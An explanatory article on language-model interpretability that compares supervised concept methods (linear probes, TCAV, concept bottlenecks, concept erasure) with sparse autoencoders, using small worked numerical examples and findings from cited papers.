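# Supervised concept methods and sparse-autoencoder features in language models

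## Concepts, activations and the two ways of connecting them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It computes these probabilities through arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Training determines the arithmetic, and no engineer decides what any particular number represents. Interpretability research tries to describe the inside of such a network in terms people can understand, and researchers have developed two families of methods for this. Supervised concept methods start with a property that someone can put into words, such as "this text is about a medical diagnosis", and look for how the numbers represent it. Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of recurring patterns in the numbers from unlabelled text, and people then have to work out what each pattern means.

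### What the numbers are

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector they started from, and researchers call the running total for each token the residual stream. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes it as a shared communication channel, because a block in the second layer can use what an attention block in the first layer adds. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for each entry in its vocabulary and uses these scores to make its prediction.

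An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Each token therefore produces 32 activations, or about 131,000 numbers, not counting those computed inside the blocks. Each activation can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a way of moving the point, and much of the field depends on the hope that some directions match properties people would recognise.

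### Why single neurons are hard to read

Reading the numbers one at a time is at least a sensible thing to try in an MLP, where the network applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, or neuron, separately. This function is often the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Treating each neuron separately somewhat encourages meaningful properties to line up with single neurons. Nothing encourages this in the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could scramble the residual stream's coordinates, undo the scrambling in the weights that read them, and have exactly the same model with different numbers in every slot.

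Even in the MLPs, interpreting a model neuron by neuron mostly fails. Image classifiers contain some clean neurons, such as curve detectors, but Elhage and colleagues report that clean neurons seem to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic. Someone who sees that neuron fire learns very little about the text, and a description of the whole model built from thousands of such neurons would be no more informative.

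### Directions and superposition

If meaning does not sit in single coordinates, it may sit in combinations of them. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a high-level property as a direction in activation space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)·w₁ + ρ₂(x)·w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)·w_d

Here h(x) is the activation for an input x, each w is a fixed direction, and each ρ(x) measures how strongly the corresponding property is present in x. If one w represents "medical" and another represents "written in French", the activation for a French medical text includes a large amount of both directions. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the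 vector for "queen".

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) separates two claims in the hypothesis. The first is that several concepts together correspond to the sum of their vectors, and the second is that the intensity of a concept corresponds to the length of its vector. A plausible engineering reason for both is that a layer typically starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs. It can therefore pick out a property that lies along a direction in a single step, whereas a property stored in a more complicated form would need several.

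The weak version of the hypothesis is that some concepts are directions, and the strong version is that all are. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that the strong version is false for some models. Their evidence for the weak version includes the success of linear classifiers on activations, of edits along directions and of sparse autoencoders. This evidence supports the weak version, but methods that look only for directions cannot measure how much of a model is represented in other ways. Both ways of connecting activations to concepts have this limit.

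A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and the properties of text that matter for predicting the next word surely number more than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra properties by using directions that are only almost at right angles. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Because these directions overlap, they interfere with one another, so when one property is present, a readout for another gives a faint false signal. Sparsity limits this interference. Most properties are absent from most texts, so properties with overlapping directions rarely occur together. Few passages, for example, concern both Byzantine art and an HTTP request.

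Shi and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a small example. A network stores three features, meaning properties it represents, as three arrows in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, measuring the activation along the three arrows gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero, which leaves the correct strengths for all three features, even though the activation has only two dimensions. If all three features are present with equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no procedure can distinguish this case from one where no feature is present.

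How well a feature can be recovered depends on how it is read as well as how it is stored. Shi and colleagues also consider two sparse, independent features that share a single number, which the first raises and the second lowers. A ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as the features grow rarer, because it errs only when both occur at once. The best linear readout never explains more than half of the variance of either feature. A low score from a linear classifier therefore does not prove that the model lacks the feature.

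Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks, but they say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often the features occurred. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Polysemantic neurons in large models fit the superposition hypothesis but do not establish it, because they can arise in other ways. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, three tokens remain possible whenever it is silent, and the average loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two features,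 two tokens are always possible, and the loss falls to about 0.7. Training would therefore favour the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. Sharkey and colleagues consider it an open question whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

### Local and global explanation

Much of the earlier work on explaining neural networks tried to explain why a network gave a particular output for a particular input. This is called a local explanation. For image classifiers, the popular form was the saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affected the classification of one picture. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the limits of these maps. If a cat's ears are brighter in one map than in another, a user still has to go through the pictures one by one to learn how much ears matter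 to the classifier's idea of a cat. The user also has no way to ask about ears in particular. The paper also cites a finding that networks with randomised weights produce maps similar to those of trained networks, which casts doubt on whether the maps explain what a network learned in training.

A global explanation describes what a model represents and uses in general. Concept-based explanation promised to provide this while still explaining individual cases. Given a direction for "striped", one can move a zebra photograph's activation slightly in that direction and see whether the score for "zebra" rises. This gives a local result for one photograph, and the fraction of all zebra photographs for which the score rises gives a global result for the class. With a language model, one can likewise ask whether a representation of medical diagnosis affected a particular answer, or whether the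 model has such a representation and how it generally uses it.

### One concept, two routes

The supervised route starts with a concept and looks for a corresponding direction in the model's activations. For the concept "this text is about a medical diagnosis", a researcher collects texts that have this property and texts that lack it, runs both sets through the model, and records the activations at some layer. A simple classifier, called a probe, then learns to separate the two groups of activations. The direction that separates them is called a concept activation vector. A related but stricter approach, the concept bottleneck model, builds named concepts into the network, which must score each concept and base its prediction on those scores.

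On the unsupervised route, the researcher finds directions first and then looks for the concept each one represents. The researcher records activations on a broad mass of text and trains a sparse autoencoder on them, a second, smaller network that is trained to rebuild each activation from a few active units out of a very large set. Each unit is called a latent, and an active latent adds its own direction in activation space to the reconstruction. A latent together with its direction is a discovered feature, and all the directions together form the dictionary. If one latent fires strongly on a hospital discharge letter, a vet's note about a limping dog and a passage from a detective novel in which a doctor examines a patient, "medical diagnosis" is a fair guess at what it stands for. If it also fires on a mechanic's report about a gearbox, "finding out what is wrong" may be better.

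Sharkey and colleagues describe the unsupervised route as starting with components and finding their roles, and the supervised route as starting with roles and finding the components that fill them. In *Position*, a paper on what sparse autoencoders are for, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish tasks that take concepts as inputs from tasks that produce them as outputs.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025), which works mainly with image models, shows that concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders both end up with a set of directions that they combine in non-negative amounts. They differ in how they choose these directions. Concept bottleneck models use labels, which tie the directions to concepts people recognise but may be incomplete or fit the model's own representations badly. Sparse autoencoders learn their directions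 without labels, which leaves the choice less constrained. Many different dictionaries of directions can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, and small changes in the training set-up can produce a very different dictionary.

### From image classifiers to language models

Kim and colleagues first circulated concept activation vectors in November 2017 and published them in 2018. They tested the method on two widely used image classifiers, where red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, and on a medical model that predicts diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. As few as 30 pictures could be enough to define a concept. Over the same years, linguists and computer scientists were training probes on language models. By 2019 they had found that a linear function of the model's vector for a word was often enough to predict the word's part of speech or, for a pronoun, the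 noun it refers to.

Unsupervised research began with neurons. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces it from 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 and Anthropic built its toy models of superposition. Polysemantic neurons limited both efforts. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. Their largest dictionary had 131,072 features, but the one they studied closely had 4,096. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) had independently arrived at the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI applied it to their commercial models Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and work on the openly available Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 followed.

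Peng and colleagues describe two large evaluations in 2025 which found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines at detecting concepts chosen in advance and at steering, which means editing a model's activations to change its output in a desired way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give the method lower priority. Peng and colleagues argue that the evaluations used the wrong task, and that the strength of sparse autoencoders is finding concepts nobody had specified.

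The definitions don't settle whether that reply succeeds. A latent is a unit in an auxiliary network, and it may fire on only part of a concept, or on a pattern that nobody would call a concept. It also has to be named, usually by another language model, and the name can be fluent but wrong. A supervised direction already has a name, but it needs checking too, because the classifier may have separated its two sets of texts by some accident of how people collected them. One method also may not be best for every task. The tasks include detecting talk of diagnosis in a text, steering a model towards it, finding a property that nobody thought to look for, accounting for everything in a layer, and auditing a model for behaviour that its developers would want to know about.

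## Starting from a named concept: probes, concept vectors and concept bottlenecks

Supervised methods depend on their labelled examples, and the texts without the concept need to be chosen as carefully as the texts with it. For example, if the concept is medical diagnosis and the texts without it are random web pages, a classifier can succeed by recognising medicine in general. Using texts about drug prices and hospital parking instead forces it to learn something closer to diagnosis. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that human concept labels take a lot of expert labour, while labels written by language models take less but vary in reliability.

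### From examples to a direction

For each text, researchers often record the last token's activation or the average over all tokens. This gives a cloud of labelled points. A logistic probe turns each point into a probability:

p(concept | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is near 1 for the positive examples and near 0 for the negative ones. The trained weights w give a direction in activation space.

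A difference-of-means direction needs no training at all. It is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

To find a concept activation vector, Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate a concept's examples from random ones, then take the vector perpendicular to the decision boundary. For a logistic classifier, this is v = w/‖w‖, the classifier's weights scaled to length 1. The negative examples can also be chosen deliberately. For example, training on pictures of brown hair with pictures of black hair as negatives gives a direction for the difference between the two colours.

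The direction then needs to be tested on examples that were not used to fit it. If a language model's activations have 4,096 numbers each, a linear boundary can separate almost any 4,097 of them, however they are labelled, so a perfect score on a few hundred training texts is not evidence that the direction captures the concept. Kim and colleagues tested their classifiers on held-out examples, a third as many as they had used for training. Classifiers for simple concepts such as colours did well on these examples at every layer of an image network, while classifiers for objects and people improved in the later layers.

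### From a direction to a TCAV score

High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations differ when the concept is present. It does not show that the difference affects the output. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, measures this by nudging an activation along the concept's direction. Write F(h) for the score that the rest of the network gives to some class, given the activation h. The sensitivity of that score to the concept, for an input x, is a directional derivative:

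S(x) = lim as ε → 0 of [F(h(x) + εv) − F(h(x))] / ε = ∇F(h(x))·v

The gradient ∇F lists how fast the score rises with each number in the activation, so one dot product gives the answer. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is positive:

TCAV = (number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

A score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" doesn't show how much a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score, because the calculation keeps only the sign of S.

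Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a different batch of random examples. They then use a two-sided t-test, corrected for multiple tests, to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, which they take to mean no relation. The test removed "dotted", which had received a high score for zebras in one layer. However, a concept that barely matters can still pass. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is more than four standard errors from 0.5.

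Some evidence suggests that TCAV scores track what a network uses. Kim and colleagues trained four image networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, which is close to chance, and they were as confident when wrong as when right.

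### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation in a layer has only two numbers. Three texts about a diagnosis have the activations (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 2), and three other texts have (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the first axis.

A linear classifier gives a different direction. The first number minus the second is 2 for every diagnosis text and 0 for every other text, so the boundary with the widest margin lies where this difference is 1. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to this boundary, so it is (1, −1)/√2, or about (0.71, −0.71).

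Now let the rest of the network compute the score for a class, "refer to a specialist", as F(a, b) = 2a + 3·max(0, b − 1). The gradient is (2, 0) when b is below 1 and (2, 3) when b is above 1. Four texts belong to the class:

| Activation | Gradient | S along the concept activation vector | S along the difference of means (length 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.41 | 2 |
| (3, 0.5) | (2, 0) | 1.41 | 2 |
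| (4, 0.5) | (2, 0) | 1.41 | 2 |
| (4, 2) | (2, 3) | −0.71 | 2 |

Three of the four sensitivities along the concept activation vector are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Along the difference of means, the score is 1. Only the method of fitting the direction differs between the two, since the examples and the network are the same. Testing significance would mean repeating the fit against other negative texts and checking whether the score stays away from 0.5.

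### Building the concepts into the model

Probes and TCAV examine a finished model, whereas a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, has the concepts in its wiring. The usual form has one layer for the concept scores c, each between 0 and 1, and another for the answer y:

c = σ(W_c h + b_c), then y = softmax(W_y c + b_y)

Each row of W_c is in effect a logistic probe, and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training needs a label for every concept as well as for the answer. A user can then see which concepts produced an answer, and can correct a wrong concept score and see the answer change. However, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the bottleneck may discard information the task needs if the concept list doesn't cover it.

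In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied the design to text. For classification, they had ChatGPT propose between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews. A sentence-similarity model then scored every text against every concept, which avoided hundreds of millions of queries to a language model. They trained a layer of concept neurons to match these scores, and a final layer to predict each class from only a few of those neurons. Compared with an ordinary fine-tuned model, the classifiers were at most about half a percentage point less accurate on two datasets and slightly more accurate on the other two, including Yelp reviews (98.1% against 97.8%).

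Part of this success comes from a questionable correction step. Sun and colleagues set a concept's target score to zero whenever the concept belongs to a different class from the text. "Overpriced" is a concept for negative reviews, so its target is zero in every positive review, even one that complains about the price. This raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average, but the concept neurons therefore learn from targets that already contain information about the correct class. When the researchers switched off the "overpriced" neuron, the predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and a checking model found a complaint about price in 79% of those reviews. In the other 21%, either the checking model missed the complaint or the neuron carried information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call concept leakage.

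Generating text is harder, because a short list of concepts isn't enough to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore placed unnamed neurons beside the named ones in a version of Llama 3 8B. The model could then learn to rely only on the unnamed neurons. To prevent this, they trained a classifier to detect the concepts in the unnamed neurons, and trained those neurons to make the classifier fail. On a dataset with 14 topics, the named neurons identified the topic of a text about 99% of the time with or without this adversarial training. But turning up one topic's neuron produced text on that topic 76% of the time with the training and 21% without it. The generated text was less fluent on some datasets. On Yelp, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it, was about twice that of text from an ordinary fine-tuned model.

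The concepts in that experiment were only the datasets' own class labels. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, a model with over 33,000 named concepts, from scratch. They annotated more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts and placed the bottleneck just before the output layer. It splits each activation into three parts:

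h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts. The second, u, is a sum of directions for a much larger number of unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, the score for each possible token splits exactly into contributions from these three parts. The split is exact however little the named concepts contribute, because ε is defined as whatever k and u leave out. It is useful only if most of the prediction passes through k, so training penalizes the model for using ε and for repeating the named concepts in u. The developers report average benchmark results within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

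### Information that the model does not use

The 14-topic experiment shows a weakness of all probing. Without adversarial training, the topic neurons detected topics almost perfectly but had little effect on what the model wrote. Someone who measured only the neurons' accuracy would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the model generates text.

A probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. This control task has no linguistic content, so a probe can succeed only by memorising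 words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its 0.1-point higher accuracy on the real task is little evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

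*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it has one fixed label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. The activations can contribute too, because they carry word identity, which determines each word's random label. The paper's own prompt-based probing method reached 74% on a control task and so looked unselective, although other tests pointed the opposite way. Selectivity is best used to compare probes on the same activations. A probe that has picked up a correlate of the property, such as text length, can also be highly selective, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is too generous in treating high selectivity as a sign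 that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

None of this shows whether the model uses what the probe finds. For that, a researcher has to change the activations. Concept erasure removes the concept's direction and checks whether the model's behaviour changes:

h′ = h − (h·v)v, with v scaled to length 1

The result again depends on which direction is erased. In the two-dimensional example, erasing the concept activation vector moves the diagnosis texts to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) and leaves the others at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The groups now overlap, but a new probe can still classify four of the six texts correctly. If the model's behaviour stays the same, the model may be using the information that remains. Erasing the difference of means, which in this example sets the first number to zero, gives both groups the same activations, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). No probe can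 then separate them, but everything else the first number carried is also lost. That loss could itself change the model's behaviour, so a fair test also erases random directions for comparison.

Madsen and colleagues, who argue for models with built-in concepts, say that such methods reduce false discoveries but still don't show whether the model uses a concept that is present in it. Erasure does provide some evidence of use. If erasing a direction changes the model's answers, the model depended on something in that direction, though it may not have been the concept. Adding the direction instead gives a second check, since the output should then move recognisably towards the concept.

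### When the labels follow another property

An intervention on a direction can succeed even if the direction has the wrong name. Kim and colleagues fitted a vector to pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEO pictures showed suits and ties. The vector represented clothing along with whatever else distinguished the examples. A vector fitted to diagnosis texts could have the same problem if most of them were hospital letters, because formal prose and the past tense would then distinguish them from the comparison texts just as well as medical content would.

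The first remedy is to choose better examples, with positive ones that include a diagnosis in a chat message, a novel and a vet's note, and negative ones that include formal hospital letters without a diagnosis. The second is to test the direction on a kind of text missing from the training set. Sorting new material by its similarity to the vector, as with the stripes, is a quick way to see what else the examples had in common.

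A control can target a confound that the researcher already suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves any advantage from position and removes any other. All 50 probes reported in the main text scored higher than this control, with an average margin in AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This rules out position as the full explanation, but it doesn't address confounds that nobody suspected.

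### Detecting a concept and writing it

In the two-dimensional example, the pair of numbers for each diagnosis text equals the pair for some non-diagnosis text plus (2, 0), so the concept changes only the first number. The classifier still gave the second number a weight of the same size as the first, but negative. This helps because both numbers also rise and fall together for some unrelated reason, such as the length of the text. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels this shared variation, so the difference shows the concept clearly.

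The weights of a detector may reflect more than the signal of interest, so they are a poor guide to how the model represents it. Haufe and colleagues made this point in 2014, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) applies it to language models. Someone who added the vector (1, −1) to an activation to produce talk of diagnosis would also push the second number down, which could have side effects. In the worked example, the fourth text had a negative sensitivity because the score F rose with the second number and the classifier's direction lowered that number.

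One correction is to multiply the detector's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. For the six example texts, the matrix has the rows (5/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 2/3). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), the direction in which the concept was written. The difference of means gave this direction without correction only because the shared variation was balanced between the groups. If the diagnosis texts had also been longer, with activations (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 3), the difference of means would have been (3, 1), and adding it would have made texts longer too. The detector's direction would not have changed. It is therefore sensible to choose a direction based on whether it will be used to detect a concept or to produce it, and to test it on that task.

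### Concepts that fill a region

All of these methods assume that one flat boundary can separate the examples. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) shows how this can fail even in a network that works well. For example, a classifier might place zebras near (1, 1), tigers near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of the four animals from the rest, so the network can classify them. But no straight line separates the striped animals (zebras and tigers) from the lions and cows, and the difference between the two groups' means is zero.

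Their remedy is to describe the concept as a region. They measure how densely the positive examples lie around a point and subtract the density of the negative ones:

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, h₊) over positives − average of κ(h, h₋) over negatives

The function κ is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. With κ = e^(−distance²) and one example per animal, the density is about 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48 at the zebras' position and the same at the tigers'. The concept activation region is roughly the set of points where ρ is positive, though in practice a support vector classifier finds the boundary with less computation. These region classifiers were substantially more accurate than linear ones on digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds, especially in the last layers.

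Crabbé and van der Schaar also replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region. For the birds, this share had a correlation of 0.86 with the proportion of each class that people had labelled with the concept, compared with 0.52 for TCAV. This comparison favours the new score because it estimates how often a concept is present in a class, which is what the human labels record, while TCAV estimates how the concept affects the output. A region also has no single direction along which to push an activation, and a more flexible classifier can memorise its training examples more easily. The case for regions is strongest when a linear probe fails on a concept that the model seems to handle well, since the probe may have failed because its boundary is linear.

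### Concepts that nobody listed

Better examples, controls and classifiers improve results only for concepts already on the list. Language models can lengthen the list, and *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that many text bottlenecks now depend on concept sets proposed by a language model, but these methods still cover only the concepts listed. Steerling-8B reports how much of each prediction passes outside its 33,000 named concepts but provides no labels for the rest.

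Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of the disease. They then used classifiers to look inside the network for the five grades that doctors use to estimate how likely the cancer is to spread. The classifiers found each grade with 90% to 100% accuracy. This is not very surprising, because doctors compute the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs. The search also depended on an existing grading system. If the network had sorted patients in some more useful way that no doctor had described, the method would have missed it, because nobody could have supplied the examples.

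## Starting from activations: how a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts, and neither did several earlier methods. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field described natural images as combinations of a few active elements from a large learned set, a technique called sparse coding. Later methods did something similar inside image classifiers. ACE (2019) clusters the activations of image segments and treats each cluster as a candidate concept. ICE (2021) and CRAFT (2023) factorise a table of activations into a small set of directions and the amount of each direction in each image. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) groups all three with dictionary learning, the family that also includes sparse autoencoders. Clustering puts every segment in exactly one cluster, which would suit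 text badly because a passage usually has several properties at once.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder has to learn both the directions that make up activations and how much of each direction a given activation contains. Its encoder computes one number for each latent:

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

A linear probe also computes w·h + b, but here there is no label for what latent i should detect. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents:

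ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here dᵢ is the direction that latent i writes, c is a fixed offset, and m is the number of latents, usually many times the length of h. Training adjusts all these weights to lower the loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents, discourages activity, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. Halving every z and doubling every d would lower this loss, because it halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing each direction's length at 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiply each latent in the penalty by the length of its direction.

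A one-step encoder is worse at finding sparse combinations than other available algorithms. Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger ones but chose the one-step encoder, partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is too computationally hard for the model's own layers to do. An encoder built like an MLP layer should recover about as much as the model can.

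Some latents stop firing during training and never recover. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these dead latents so that they point at activations the autoencoder reconstructs badly. The problem is worse in larger autoencoders. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents died without preventive measures. They cut this to 7% in their largest autoencoder by initializing the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining error.

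### One pass through a four-latent dictionary

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has four latents. Medicine adds (1, 0) to the activation, French adds (0, 1), sport adds (−1, 0) and program code adds (0, −1). The four directions fit in two dimensions only because medicine rarely occurs with sport and French rarely occurs with code. Let each latent's encoder weights equal one of these directions, with a bias of −0.5 for every latent, an offset c of zero and λ = 1.

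A token in a French medical text has the activation (3, 2). The encoder computes 2.5 for medicine, 1.5 for French, −3.5 for sport and −2.5 for code, and the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. The decoder returns 2.5·(1, 0) + 1.5·(0, 1) = (2.5, 1.5). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the penalty is 4, so the loss is 4.5.

With a bias of zero, the latents would be 3 and 2 and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the loss would be 5. Training therefore produces a slightly inaccurate reconstruction, which has a lower loss. For a single latent whose true strength is t, the loss (t − z)² + λz is lowest at z = t − λ/2, so the L1 penalty reduces every active latent by the same amount, an effect researchers call shrinkage.

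### Four ways to limit the active latents

Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, known as L0. The L1 penalty is a substitute that gradient-based training can optimize. Newer designs control this number more directly. The table applies four sparsity rules to the French medical token and to a nearly empty token, perhaps a comma, whose activation is (0.4, 0.1). The encoder bias is −0.5 for the L1 row and zero for the others.

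| Sparsity rule | Latents on (3, 2) | Latents on (0.4, 0.1) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 2.5 and 1.5 | none | 0.67 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 4.01 |
| BatchTopK, average of 1 | 3 and 2 | none | 0.17 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 3 and 2 | none | 0.17 |

TopK keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. This let Gao and colleagues drop the L1 penalty, which causes shrinkage, and choose the number of active latents in advance. But a comma gets as many latents as a token in a dense technical sentence. In the example, TopK keeps a latent for the nearly empty token and drops the French latent from the French token.

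BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the n × k largest latent activations across n tokens, so the number of active latents averages k per token but can vary from one token to the next. In their trained autoencoder, some tokens had one active latent and others had more than 80. After training, there may be no batch to compare against, so they use a single global threshold instead, calculated by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch.

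JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. Readings above the threshold pass through unchanged, and lower ones become zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) motivate this in *Jumping Ahead* with the example of a latent that gives weak positive readings even when its property is absent. A plain ReLU lets these false positives through, and lowering the bias to remove them also reduces the true readings. JumpReLU's threshold controls whether the latent fires without changing how strongly it fires.

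The loss penalises L0, the number of active latents, directly. This makes the thresholds hard to train, because a tiny change in a threshold affects almost no activations, so the gradient is zero. But the average loss over many activations changes smoothly, and training estimates the slope of this average from the readings close to each threshold. The number of active latents depends on the penalty weight λ, so reaching a particular average takes several training runs.

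Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed activations on Gemma 2 9B at least as well as TopK for the same average number of active latents. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat both on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but its reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more with 32 or 64 active latents per token. Randomly chosen features from JumpReLU and TopK were about equally interpretable when Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people and language models examine them. The choice of rule seems to affect reconstruction accuracy more than how well people can understand the features.

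### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model, and in 2023 it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

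| Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Living latents, approximately | Latents descended from "San Francisco" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

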